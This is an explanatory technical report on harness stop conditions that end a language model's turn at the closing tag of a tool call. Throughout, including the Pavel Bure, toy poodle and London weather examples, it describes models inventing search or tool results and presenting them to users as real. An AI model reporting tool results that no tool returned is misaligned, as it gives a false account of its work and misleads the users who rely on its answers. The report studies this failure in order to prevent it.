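# Stopping a language model at the closing tag of a tool call: one action per turn and the prevention of fabricated tool outputs

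## Models, tools and the program between them

A large language model takes in text and writes text to follow it. Developers connect models to tools such as search engines, calculators and code interpreters so that answers can draw on current facts and exact arithmetic. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format. A separate program reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The model has to stop writing once the request is complete. Otherwise it can make up the tool's result and base its answer to the user on it. A common safeguard is to stop generation at the marker that closes the request, so that each turn ends after one request or one answer.

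### How a language model produces text

Language models work with tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For any sequence of tokens, a model M gives every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, a paper about a model that learned to call tools, write this probability as

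$$p_M(z_{n+1} \mid z_1, \dots, z_n)$$

The tokens to the right of the bar are the context: the developer's instructions, the user's question and whatever text has accumulated since. Software around the model picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token. Under sampling it draws at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often, so the same question can lead to different text on different occasions. The probability of a passage of m tokens is the product of the individual steps:

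$$p_M(z_{n+1}, \dots, z_{n+m} \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} p_M(z_{n+k} \mid z_1, \dots, z_{n+k-1})$$

Text generation has no natural end, because there is always a next token to predict. Developers therefore train models to mark the end of a turn with a special token. They also set a maximum length, and can tell the software to halt when a particular piece of text appears.

Generating text does not open a network connection or carry out a calculation on request. One example in Schick and colleagues' paper is a sentence that needs the percentage of participants who passed a test, 400 out of 1,400. A model working alone will write digits that are probable in that sentence, but they may be wrong. If it writes "Calculator(400 / 1400)" instead, it has only added characters to a document. Another program has to detect those characters, do the division and insert 0.29 into the text, after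 which the model can easily continue with "29%".

### The harness and its vocabulary

The harness is the program that supplies the model with its context, reads what the model writes, runs the requested tool and adds the result to the context. The programmer Simon Willison published a small harness in March 2023. In *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs* (2023), he explains that the developer implements some actions, teaches the model how to ask for them, and feeds the results back in.

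The running example is a question about ice hockey from the demonstration code for *Search-R1*, a method for training language models to use a search engine while working through a problem (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Mike Barnett is a Canadian hockey executive who spent two decades as an agent for players. The question is which of the players he represented later became general manager of CSKA Moscow, a Russian club. The answer depends on who Barnett's clients were and which of them later ran the club. A model could try to answer from memory, but a search can check both facts.

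Search-R1's prompt sets out a format based on tags, which are paired markers in angle brackets. The model should put a search query between `<search>` and `</search>`. Results will appear between `<information>` and `</information>`, and the final answer belongs between `<answer>` and `</answer>`. The slash distinguishes a closing tag from an opening one. The start of an episode then looks like this:

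```
Question: Which player represented by Mike Barnett
became general manager of CSKA Moscow?

<search> players represented by agent Mike Barnett </search>

<information>
[the search engine's real result must go here]
</information>
```

The wording of the query is illustrative, and the transcript omits the reasoning that the prompt asks the model to write before it searches. The transcript is one continuous text, but a person wrote the question and the model wrote the line with the search tags. The harness must supply everything from the opening information tag to the closing one, by getting the passages from the search engine and wrapping them in the tags.

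Three terms help distinguish these contributions. A turn runs from when the harness calls the model until generation ends. An action is the tool call or final answer that the model produces in a turn; here it is a search. An observation is text that a tool actually returned and that the harness inserted into the context. In the transcript, the first turn ends at `</search>`, and the second should begin only after the harness has inserted the observation.

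A stop condition is a rule that determines when a turn ends. The model generates text one token at a time, so the software can check the text after each token and halt when a chosen string (a stop string) or vocabulary item (a stop token) appears. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, generation stops at the closing search tag, the closing answer tag or the model's end-of-sequence token. If the model has requested a search, the software runs the query, appends the result and calls the model again, up to a fixed number of actions.

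Once the closing tag of a tool call appears, the software stops requesting tokens from the model, so the model cannot write anything after the tag in that turn. An instruction in the prompt to wait for results only changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow, so the model may still continue.

### Origins in ReAct, Toolformer and LangChain

The pattern took its familiar form in October 2022, when Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, combined written reasoning with tool use. They describe an agent that at each time step t receives an observation $o_t$ from its environment and takes an action $a_t$ on the basis of the context

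$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

ReAct added "thoughts" to the ordinary actions. A thought is free text that changes the context but has no effect on the outside world, and so brings back no observation. ReAct formally counts a thought as a kind of action, but this report does not, because a thought makes no request. For question answering, the model repeated a sequence of thought, action and observation. Its actions were to search Wikipedia for an entry, look up a phrase within the page, and finish with an answer.

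Yao and colleagues prompted their main model, Google's PaLM-540B, with examples of this format instead of retraining it. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, the prompt held six handwritten examples with thoughts, actions and observations. In the resulting transcripts, they attribute the thoughts and actions to the model and the observations to the environment.

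The HotpotQA notebook in *ReAct Prompting* (Yao, 2023), the published code for running the method on OpenAI's GPT-3, enforces that division of labor with a stop string. It prompts the model to continue from the label "Thought 1:" and sets the stop string to a line break followed by "Observation 1:". The model can therefore write a thought and an action, but generation ends when it starts the line reserved for the result. The harness separates the thought from the action, runs the action against Wikipedia, and adds the observation label and the real text to the prompt. It then starts step 2, raising the number in the stop string to match. If the model has not finished after seven steps, the harness submits an empty answer.

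The same collection of code includes a version for ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, where each action takes up one line and the stop string is a line break. Here the examples do give thoughts a reply, and when the model writes a thought, the harness inserts "OK." where the game's response would go. It can do this because it controls everything that goes into the result slot.

Real observations changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. Yao and colleagues labeled 200 HotpotQA transcripts by hand, half from ReAct and half from a method in which the model reasoned without tools. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the tool-free method's failures and none of ReAct's. Among correct answers, 14% of the tool-free transcripts contained something invented, compared with 6% of ReAct's. ReAct was still slightly less accurate on HotpotQA overall (27.4% against 29.4%), and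 23% of its failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. These figures compare having a tool with having none. They do not isolate the effect of the stop string, because the comparison did not include a ReAct model that was free to write its own observations.

Toolformer, published in February 2023, relied on training where ReAct relied on examples in the prompt. Schick and colleagues took GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and had it insert possible tool calls into a large body of ordinary text. They ran those calls and kept only the ones whose results helped. Their test compares two losses, where a loss measures how badly the model predicts the words that follow:

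$$L_i^- - L_i^+ \ge \tau_f$$

$L_i^+$ is the model's loss when it sees both the call and its result. $L_i^-$ is the lower of its losses with no call and with the call but no result. The test kept a call at position $i$ only if $L_i^+$ was lower than $L_i^-$ by at least the threshold $\tau_f$, so the returned text itself had to improve prediction.

Toolformer stops generation in two different places. While collecting candidate calls, Schick and colleagues stopped at the closing tag, treating it as the end of the sequence, and discarded any attempt in which the model failed to produce it. In the finished model, the result sits inside the call, after an arrow, so the model would already have filled in the result by the time it reached the closing tag. The harness therefore interrupts decoding when the model writes the arrow, calls the tool, inserts the response and the closing tag, and lets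 generation resume. In general, the stop must fall after the request is complete and before the first token of the result, and the location of that point depends on the format.

In LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, the function that builds a ReAct agent applies the ReAct stop by default, through a setting called `stop_sequence`. The documentation, LangChain's *create_react_agent*, describes the stop as "Observation:" and gives its purpose as "to avoid hallucinates". The source code uses a line break followed by "Observation", with no colon or step number, and attaches that string to every call to the model. Other agents in the library use similar stops. Supermodel's *_stop()*, a reference page for the code, lists one that stops at its observation label after either a line break or a line break and a tab.

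The documentation lets developers switch the setting off if their model does not support stop sequences, which removes the protection but leaves the prompt unchanged. LangChain now describes the function as older and poorly suited to production use, and recommends a newer one. The underlying cycle has lasted better. *The Art of Prompt Design*, from the documentation of another library, Guidance, describes "the standard tool use paradigm" as running the selected action, inserting the observation into the prompt and repeating until an answer appears.

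### The result slot is more text to continue

In the hockey example, after the model writes `</search>`, a search engine has to receive the query and return passages. But the closing tag only adds one more token to the model's context, and the next-token probability is as well defined here as it was in the middle of the query. The formula has no term for who is supposed to write the next token, and no value that means "wait".

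The context also strongly suggests what comes next. Search-R1's prompt names the information tags and explains that search results will appear between them. Each of the six HotpotQA examples in the ReAct prompt shows observations following actions. LangChain's sample prompt includes "Observation: the result of the action" in the list of lines that make up the format the model should use. Nothing in that list indicates that the line comes from anywhere else, so on a literal reading the model should write the observation too.

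If no stop condition intervenes, a probable continuation of the search request is an opening information tag followed by an encyclopedia-style passage about Mike Barnett and his clients. Such a passage is a fabricated observation, meaning text that the model wrote itself in the place of a tool result. It might name the right player, if the model has the fact from training, or it might name someone who never worked with Barnett. In either case it enters the context just as a retrieved passage would, and the tokens of the final answer depend on it in the same way. A transcript with a fabricated passage can match one with a retrieved passage character for character, differing only in whether the harness ran a search.

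## Why a model writes the tool's reply when nothing stops it

### Two sources of text in one episode

An episode of tool use mixes text from the model with text from the world, and one can write its probability as a product that keeps them apart. Let $x$ be the question, and let $a_t$ be everything the model writes in turn $t$, ending in an action. Let $o_t$ be the observation that follows, and let $h_t$ be the context at the start of turn $t$: the question and all earlier actions and observations. For an episode that ends with an answer in turn $T$,

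$$P(a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T \mid x) = \left[\prod_{t=1}^{T-1} p_M(a_t \mid h_t)\; p_W(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)\right] p_M(a_T \mid h_T)$$

The model's distribution $p_M$ gives the probability of a turn as the product of its next-token probabilities. The world's distribution $p_W$ gives the probability that the tool returns a particular text, which depends on things outside the context, such as which pages a search engine has indexed. In one of the household-game transcripts from Yao and colleagues, the agent tries to clean a knife with a sink while still at a countertop, and the game returns "Nothing happens." A model filling in that line itself could easily have written that the knife was now clean.

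In *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization*, a method for training tool-using models, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) include only the factors for the model's own output in their formula for the probability of an episode. Observations appear to the right of the conditioning bar, as context for later tokens.

Without a stop condition, the model's own guess takes the place of the world's factor:

$$p_W(o_t \mid h_t, a_t) \;\longrightarrow\; p_M(\tilde{o}_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

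The tilde marks a fabricated observation. Every factor in the product now comes from the model, and the episode is a single generated text formatted like an exchange with a tool.

### What a fabricated observation can add

In the hockey example, let $Y$ be the player who really became general manager of CSKA Moscow. A search engine's passage depends on $Y$, because people wrote about the appointment after it happened. A fabricated passage depends only on the context, the model's weights (the numbers that training fixed) and the random draws of the sampling software. Those draws have nothing to do with ice hockey. For anyone who already takes full account of the context and the weights, therefore,

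$$P(Y = y \mid h, a, \tilde{o}) = P(Y = y \mid h, a)$$

The passage may still be correct, and a reader might even learn from it what the model has stored. But the model could have given the same fact in a direct answer, and presenting it as a search result does not make it more likely to be true.

The model's own probabilities can move all the same. Let $b(y)$ be the probability it gives to answer $y$ if it answers at once, and $b(y \mid \tilde{o})$ the probability after it has written the passage $\tilde{o}$. "Belief" is a convenient name for these numbers and implies nothing about a state of mind. If all the model's probabilities came from one consistent joint distribution, the law of total probability would give

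$$\sum_{\tilde{o}} p_M(\tilde{o} \mid h, a)\; b(y \mid \tilde{o}) = b(y)$$

The belief remains $b(y)$ on average over all the passages the model might write. But an actual episode contains only one of those passages, and the belief after it can be far from $b(y)$.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how far. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and the model gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. Suppose also that these figures are well calibrated, so that over many such questions the candidates turn out to be right that often. A real search returns a passage naming the right player 80% of the time and each of the wrong players 10% of the time, and the model's probabilities reflect this. The chance that the model writes a passage naming A is then

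$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.45$$

By Bayes' rule, its belief in A after writing that passage is 0.40 / 0.45, or about 89%. The same calculation for the other passages gives:

| Fabricated passage names | Chance of this passage | Belief in A afterwards | Belief in B afterwards | Belief in C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 88.9% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| B | 31% | 16.1% | 77.4% | 6.5% |
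| C | 24% | 20.8% | 12.5% | 66.7% |
| Weighted average | | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Whichever passage it writes, the model ends up with at least two thirds of its belief on the player named there. If it answers with that player, its confidence averages 80%. After a real search that confidence would be justified, because the named player would be right 80% of the time. After a fabricated one, the answer is right with probability

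$$0.45 \times 0.5 + 0.31 \times 0.3 + 0.24 \times 0.2 = 0.366$$

That is worse than the 50% the model would score by naming A straight away. Greedy decoding would avoid this loss, since the model would always write the passage naming A and be right half the time. But the probability it assigns to A would still rise to 89% for no reason.

Real models do not fit the ideal exactly. The two sides of the averaging equation involve different contexts, one with the passage and one without, and nothing forces a trained network to make them agree. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a similar equality, the martingale property, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* In their example, half the patients in a drug trial have reported their outcomes and a language model generates the other half. On average, the made-up patients should not change the prediction for the next real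 one. In synthetic experiments with models including Llama 2 and GPT-4, the property held when the models generated short runs of data but failed on longer runs, where the predictions drifted. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucinations". Their data were repeated draws whose order does not matter. A search passage does not have that structure, so the result applies to it only by analogy.

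The drift may also have a direction. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had models reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions and reviews of academic papers. A second model rated the belief expressed at the start and at the end of the reasoning. They then fitted the line

$$\Delta b = \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon$$

where $\Delta b$ is the change in belief. For an ideal reasoner $\beta_1$ is zero, because the starting belief does not predict which way new evidence will push. He and colleagues found that it did predict this across a wide range of models and prompts, with beliefs tending to move further toward the side they started on. They studied reasoning and debate, not invented tool results. If fabricated passages have the same effect, the average in the bottom row of the table would not stay at 50% for A but would creep upward.

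Imagined observations can still be useful. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) trains agents to predict what they would see after each of several planned moves in games such as Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and to choose later moves based on those predictions. This helps an agent work out the consequences of what it already has in its context and weights. After a batch of moves, the environment returns a real observation, and the agent starts its next round of planning from that. A model that fabricates a search result and then answers the user never receives a real observation that could correct its mistake.

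### Self-delusion in sequence models

The toy model goes wrong because it treats its own output as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this error for sequence models in general and calls it self-delusion.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize in it and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Someone trains a model on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew. The model predicts these records very well. When it sees the expert open box 1, it can correctly infer that the prize is in box 1. But when the model chooses a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks each box with probability one half. It then draws the same inference from its own choice as it would from the expert's, and predicts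 a prize with certainty when the true chance is still one half.

The location of the prize, $\theta$, is a hidden common cause: it determined both the expert's choice and what the expert found. It had no influence on the model's choice. Ortega and colleagues mark this difference with the notation $do(a)$, which means that something outside the usual causal process set the value $a$. The two ways of updating are

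$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\, P(\theta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta)$$

The left formula is correct for the expert's choices, and the right formula is correct for the model's own. Generally, data should count as evidence only if it comes from outside the model.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picked the best machine 60% of the time. The imitating model played twenty rounds without being told which machine was best. The paper shows three runs in which the model counted its own past choices as evidence, and in two of them it settled on a wrong machine. It also shows three runs in which the model treated those choices as interventions, and in all of them it ended up mostly on the best machine.

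A language model has no built-in way to apply the $do$ rule, because it computes the probability of the next token from its own words in the same way as from everyone else's. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined chat in which a fast-food assistant says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer says the menu is tacos, and the assistant agrees, but when asked again it answers cheeseburgers.

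Their examples mostly concern actions, whereas a fabricated observation appears where the tool's reply should be. The rule still applies, because it depends on where the text came from and not on its label. In the hockey example, the hidden common cause is what really happened at the club, which affects both a real search result and the correct answer. If the model treated its invented passage as an intervention, its beliefs would stay at 50%, 30% and 20%. Instead, it treats the passage as a search result, and its belief in A jumps to 89%. A stop condition ensures that the text in the result slot is real evidence, so the model is right to treat it as such, but it does not teach the model to tell its own inventions from real results.

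The damage from a fabricated passage depends on what else is in the context. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small where outside observations already provide a lot of information about the hidden cause. If an earlier, real search had returned the general manager's name, an invented second passage would probably change little. The danger is greatest on the first search, when the model has only its weights to rely on.

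The stop also leaves the model's other text in place. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that does not know who wrote a research paper, guesses "Maxwell", and then treats Maxwell as the author in later sentences. A guess like this can get into a search query or the reasoning before it, and it stays in the context after the harness inserts a real result. Even a model that says it cannot call the tools may go on to treat a guess as fact. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of language models diagnosing faults in cloud computing systems, has a failure category for such cases, in which the model assumes what a log would show and then uses that as fact in its conclusion.

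Further training can reduce the problem. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining a predictive model on its own actions and their real consequences removes this kind of delusion in the limit. They showed the improvement in small models playing simple games, a much simpler setting than a language model using a search engine. The theory also covers only what happens once the invented text is in the context, not why the model starts writing it.

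### What makes the model continue

Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library*, a lesson in its course on AI agents, demonstrates the problem with very little code. It asks the Llama 4 Scout model for the weather in London. With no stop string, the model writes a correct request for the weather tool, continues with "Observation:" and a report of partly cloudy skies and 12°C, then gives that report to the user as its final answer. With the same prompt and "Observation:" as the stop string, the output ends after the request. The lesson's actual weather function, a stand-in that always returns the same sentence, reports sun and low temperatures, which doesn't match the model's invented report.

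The prompt in that lesson only lists the lines of the format, including one for the observation, which is described as "unique, complete, and the source of truth". It contains no worked example of a full exchange, so a model can fabricate an observation without a complete transcript to copy. The prompt in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) gives only the tool descriptions and the form of a call, and some models still reported results without running any tool, in up to 42.5% of episodes depending on the model.

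Worked examples, like the six in the ReAct prompt, may still make a model more likely to continue past the tool call, since these models are good at continuing a pattern in the context. This is an inference, and the practical evidence on examples concerns output quality in general rather than fabrication. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) reports that the developers tried putting sample ReAct loops in the prompt and dropped them because output quality got worse. A proper test would run one model without the stop and count fabricated observations with and without the examples.

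Training text is another likely cause. Ordinary documents, such as programming tutorials, often show a command followed by its output, so a model that predicts them well has to predict the output too. Developers can also train this ability directly. *Agent models* (2025) includes the environment's replies among the text the model learns to predict in the last stage of supervised training, so that it can produce them alongside its own actions. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) does something similar for terminal agents, because predicting a command's output requires anticipating what the command will do. Its deployed agent never has to generate an observation, since the harness supplies them all. Both methods give a model practice at writing tool results, which should make fluent fabrications easier if the harness fails to stop it. They do not necessarily make fabrication more frequent,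 because a model can learn to predict terminal output and also learn to end its turn before it.

That depends on the end-of-turn token. Once the request is complete, this token competes with every other item in the vocabulary. If the model has seen plenty of turns that end right after a tool call, the token should have a high probability there. If most of its training turns ran on to a full answer, the probability may be much lower. Small gaps add up over an episode. Suppose the model ends its turn correctly with probability $e$ after each call, independently of the other calls. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ calls is

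$$1 - e^{\,n}$$

With $e = 0.98$ and ten calls, this is about 18%. The independence assumption is probably optimistic, because after one fabricated observation the context contains an example of the model continuing past a call.

The evidence for this cause is indirect. Gurram's thirteen models ran in the same harness but differed greatly in how often they reported results that no tool had returned. This suggests that training matters, but does not isolate the role of the end-of-turn token. The semiconductor team found that Mixtral handled the standard ReAct prompt correctly, while Llama 3 models failed to stop at the word "Observation". They suspected a difference in tokenization. If so, the problem may be in how the stop string was matched, not in the model's readiness to end its turn. Measuring the probability of the end-of-turn token right after a completed call would distinguish these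 explanations.

### Telling the model to wait

An obvious and easy remedy is to tell the model to stop and wait for the result. Willison's 2023 harness tells the model to write PAUSE after each action. *Implementing the ReAct LLM Agent pattern the hard way and the easy way* (2024), a tutorial based on his code, uses the prompt "You run in a loop of THOUGHT, ACTION, PAUSE, OBSERVATION." In the transcripts Willison published, which he calls "very cherry-picked", the model writes PAUSE and ends its turn, and the program then runs a Wikipedia search.

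But PAUSE is ordinary text, so the model keeps generating after it unless the model emits its end-of-turn token or the harness uses PAUSE as a stop string. The quoted line also makes OBSERVATION part of the model's loop, the same ambiguity as in LangChain's sample prompt.

A student on an online course ran into this problem after switching the example code to a different model. In *For lesson 1*, a post on the course's forum, the student asks the agent how much a toy poodle weighs. The model requests the dog-weight tool, writes PAUSE, and immediately makes up an observation of 4 to 6 pounds. It then asks a calculator for the average, writes PAUSE again, makes up the result 5.0, and tells the user that a toy poodle weighs 5 pounds on average. Both times, the model wrote PAUSE as instructed but kept generating text. The arithmetic is correct, which makes the answer look more reliable than it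 is, but the weights didn't come from a tool. This is only one user's report, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The search prompt in *Agent-Omit* (Ning, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a method for trimming old text from an agent's context, is more explicit. It tells the model to issue its search and "then STOP", forbids writing the tool's response or an answer at that point, and says that the result will come from outside. This removes the ambiguity in the PAUSE prompt. However, the experiments do not measure the instruction's effect on its own, because they test what to trim and Ning and colleagues also trained their models on the format.

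A good instruction in the prompt probably makes the model more likely to end its turn. Suppose it cuts the failure rate from 10% per call to 1%. By the formula above, the share of ten-call episodes with at least one fabricated observation falls from about 65% to about 10%. That is a large improvement, but nothing in the text would show which episodes still contained an invented result.

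## The stopping loop, step by step

A stop condition works as part of the harness's loop. Search-R1's loop is easy to follow in detail because Jin and colleagues published it as a short algorithm.

### Search-R1's rollout algorithm

The algorithm produces a rollout, which is one complete episode of model text and observations. The version below simplifies the wording, and *B* is the maximum number of actions.

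```
context ← instructions and question
actions ← 0

while actions < B:
    turn ← empty
    repeat:
        token ← next token from the model, given context + turn
        add token to turn
    until token is </search>, </answer> or end of sequence
    add turn to context

    if turn contains <search> ... </search>:
        query  ← the text between the search tags
        result ← search engine(query)
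        add <information> result </information> to context
    else if turn contains <answer> ... </answer>:
        return context
    else:
        add "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." to context

    actions ← actions + 1

return context
```

The inner loop produces one turn. The software adds each token to the text before checking whether to stop, so the text keeps the closing tag and the model has the complete request in its context on later turns. The algorithm treats each tag as a single token, but in practice a tag often takes up several, which makes it harder to detect.

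When the turn ends, the harness looks for a search query only in the text the model has just written. The prompt contains a sample query and a sample answer, "xxx", inside the same tags the model uses, and a retrieved passage could contain such tags too. A harness that scanned the entire context might run a query the model never wrote, or return "xxx" to the user.

If there is a search, the harness sends the text between the tags to the search engine. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the engine searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returns three passages, with the retrieved text limited to 500 tokens. If there is no search but there is an answer, the episode ends. If there is neither, the harness adds the "rethink" message. This happens, for example, when the model ends its turn after some reasoning without asking for anything, or writes a closing search tag without an opening one.

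Each pass through the outer loop uses one action, even if the turn is invalid. Jin and colleagues set the action limit, *B*, to 4. Since the answer is also an action, the model can search at most three times before answering. If its fourth action is a search, the harness runs the query and inserts the result, but the loop ends before the model can use it.

In one published transcript that reaches this limit, the model has to find where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. It searches for the perfume, then for Britney Spears's birthplace, then for McComb, Mississippi, and gives McComb as its answer in its fourth and last action. It already had the answer after the second search, and Jin and colleagues interpret the third as the model verifying its conclusion.

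### Two searches and an answer

Answering the hockey question takes three actions. The reasoning and passages in the trace below are illustrative, but the answer, Sergei Fedorov, is real.

| Text added to the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Instructions, and the question about Mike Barnett and CSKA Moscow | Developer and user |
| I need to find out which players Barnett represented. `<search> players represented by agent Mike Barnett </search>` | Model, turn 1 |
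| `<information>` Doc 1 (Title: "Mike Barnett") ... His clients included Wayne Gretzky, Brett Hull and Sergei Fedorov ... `</information>` | Harness, with text from the search engine |
| Fedorov is Russian, so I should check whether he ran the club. `<search> Sergei Fedorov general manager CSKA Moscow </search>` | Model, turn 2 |
| `<information>` Doc 1 (Title: "Sergei Fedorov") ... After his playing career he became general manager of CSKA Moscow ... `</information>` | Harness, with text from the search engine |
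| Fedorov was a client of Barnett's and ran the club. `<answer> Sergei Fedorov </answer>` | Model, turn 3 |

When the model searches for Fedorov, a retrieved passage has already linked him to Barnett. The answer is then based on two passages from outside the model.

### The same episode without the stop

Now suppose the harness lets the model write until it emits its end-of-sequence token, and the model does not emit one after its first request. Its first turn could look like this:

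```
<search> players represented by agent Mike Barnett </search>

<information> Doc 1 (Title: "Mike Barnett") ... His clients
included Wayne Gretzky, Brett Hull and Pavel Bure ... </information>

<search> Pavel Bure general manager CSKA Moscow </search>

<information> Doc 1 (Title: "Pavel Bure") ... After retiring,
Bure became general manager of CSKA Moscow ... </information>

<answer> Pavel Bure </answer>
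```

The model wrote all of this before the search engine received any query. The passages are plausible because Bure did play for CSKA Moscow and manage Russia's team at the 2006 Olympics, but he never became the club's general manager. The agreement between the two passages is no evidence that either is correct, because the second didn't come from an independent source. The model wrote it with the first passage already in its context.

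Jin and colleagues also gave the perfume question to a model they had trained without a search engine. It wrongly assumed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. If a model with that belief could write its own search results, it would probably invent a passage about Beyoncé's perfume.

### What the loop guarantees

In the notation of the previous section, the harness builds the next context after a tool call by joining the old context $h_t$, the model's turn $a_t$ and the observation $o_t$:

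$$h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t)$$

The loop can guarantee that real results follow every call, provided that it meets these conditions:

- A completed call is always the last thing in $a_t$. Generation stops at the closing tag, and the harness discards anything beyond it.
- $a_t$ never contains a result block, or even the opening tag of one.
- After a call, the harness runs that call and adds its result $o_t$ before it asks the model for another token.

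Under these conditions, the text right after each call is always that call's real result, and every result block in the episode comes from the harness. Both properties hold at the start, when there are no calls or results apart from the sample tags in the prompt, which the harness ignores. Each turn preserves them, because the model can add at most one call, which must be at the end of the turn, and cannot add a result block. The harness then adds the real result after the call.

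The model can't write an answer or a second request between a call and its result. The formula for an episode's probability still includes the world's factor $p_W$ for every observation.

Stopping at the closing tag guarantees only that the result text came from the tool. A search engine can still return an outdated or irrelevant passage, and the model can still misread a good one.

If the software recognizes the tags correctly, Search-R1's algorithm meets the first and third conditions. It does not enforce the condition that the model must not write a result block.

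### The opening result tag

The opening tag `<information>` is not among the algorithm's stops. A model can therefore write the following in a single turn:

```
I need to find out which players Barnett represented.

<information> Doc 1 (Title: "Mike Barnett") ... His client
Pavel Bure became general manager of CSKA Moscow ... </information>

<answer> Pavel Bure </answer>
```

Generation stops at the closing answer tag. The harness finds an answer and no search in the turn, so it returns the answer. The stop condition has worked correctly, but the answer rests on a fabricated observation. The same thing can happen if the model opens a search and writes the query but goes on to `<information>` without closing the search.

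A model trained extensively on the format has probably seen result blocks only after completed searches, so it should rarely open one elsewhere. A model that was not trained on the format and relies only on the prompt may be more likely to do so, since the prompt names the information tags and describes their contents.

The simplest fix is to make `<information>` a stop string as well. This brings Search-R1's total to three, within the typical limit of four per request given in *Stopping Criteria*, a set of undated personal notes on text generation. The harness should keep a closing search tag in the context, because it completes a request, but remove an opening information tag. Otherwise the model's next turn starts inside an open result block, and the model will most likely fill it in.

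After removing the tag, the harness can treat the turn as an invalid action. If the model opened a search tag without closing it, the harness could instead add the closing tag and run the query, though this means guessing where the query was supposed to end.

Alternatively, the harness can let the turn finish and then reject it if it contains an information tag. This also keeps the fabricated text out of the context, but the model still spends time generating it. Both methods will occasionally catch harmless text, such as a remark in the model's reasoning about the contents of "the `<information>` block". If such a false alarm counts as an action, it uses up a quarter of a four-action budget.

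### Stopping where the action ends or where the result begins

ReAct's code for HotpotQA stops generation at the observation label, where the result would begin, rather than at the end of the request. This usually makes no difference, because stopping at either point prevents the model from inventing a result after it writes a request.

The difference appears when the model skips the result altogether. In ReAct's format, a model could write

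```
Action 1: Search[Mike Barnett]
Thought 2: Barnett represented Pavel Bure, who later ran the club.
Action 2: Finish[Pavel Bure]
```

The label "Observation 1:" never appears, so the stop never triggers, and the model goes from its request to a final answer in one turn. A stop at the end of the first action would have prevented this, but that stop doesn't catch a model that opens a result block without having made a request. The table compares the two stops in Search-R1's format.

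| What the model would write | Stop at `</search>` | Stop at `<information>` |
|---|---|---|
| A search, then an invented result | Ends the turn after the search | Ends the turn before the invented text |
| A search, then an answer, with no result block | Ends the turn after the search | Has no effect |
| A search, then another search | Ends the turn after the first search | Has no effect |
| An invented result block, with no completed search | Has no effect | Ends the turn before the invented text |

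Using both stops covers all four cases. If a format allows only one, stopping at the end of the action is usually better, because the model most needs a result right after it writes a request.

A closing tag also shows that the request is complete. If generation ends because the model has reached its maximum length, the last line may be half a query. *Stopping Criteria* recommends always checking the reported reason a turn ended, since treating a cut-off reply as complete causes errors later. In Search-R1's format, a request cut off by the length limit has no closing tag, so the harness won't run it. ReAct's observation label can't help with this, because a cut-off turn never reaches it.

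Some formats have no distinct closing tag. ReAct's requests end in a square bracket, which could also appear in the model's reasoning. This may be why the HotpotQA code stops generation at the observation label, but in ReAct's household game, generation stops at the line break that ends the action.

ReAct's numbered labels also require a different stop string at each step. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.experience.rollouts*, part of a library for training models, has a general way to handle this. After each turn, the environment (the software that runs the tools and scores the episode) returns its observations and the stop strings for the next turn. A harness could change the stops during an episode in the same way, for instance to accept only an answer when the budget is nearly used up.

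### One action per turn in chemistry and code verification

Newer systems often limit the model to one action per turn, though their tools are more varied than a single search engine. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained models to answer chemistry questions that need two to six tool calls, where later calls depend on the results of earlier ones. An episode lasts at most 16 turns. In each turn, the model reasons briefly and writes one tool call, then a server runs the tool and adds the result. The episode ends when the model writes a line beginning with "Answer:".

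One of their transcripts shows why the turn needs to end at the call. The user asks for the molecular weight of a compound, which the model has to look up using the compound's number in the PubChem database. It calls a tool to find the database number, and the server returns 612298. The model passes it to a second tool, which returns a weight of 217.06. Dariani and colleagues point out that the database number appears nowhere in the question and that the model could not have guessed it.

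A fabricated result can make later, real results misleading. If the model had invented a number and then called the second tool properly, the tool might have returned the weight of a different compound, and the user could not easily have seen that this real result described the wrong substance.

Dariani and colleagues' system prompt tells the model to work "strictly ONE step at a time", write exactly one call and wait for the result. They credit this instruction with forcing the model to alternate between reasoning and tool results, but the models apparently did not always follow it. With one call in each of its 16 turns, an episode could contain at most 16 calls, but a version of the model trained without a penalty for extra calls averaged 18.33 per question. Some of its turns probably contained more than one call, which stopping at the end of the first call would have prevented.

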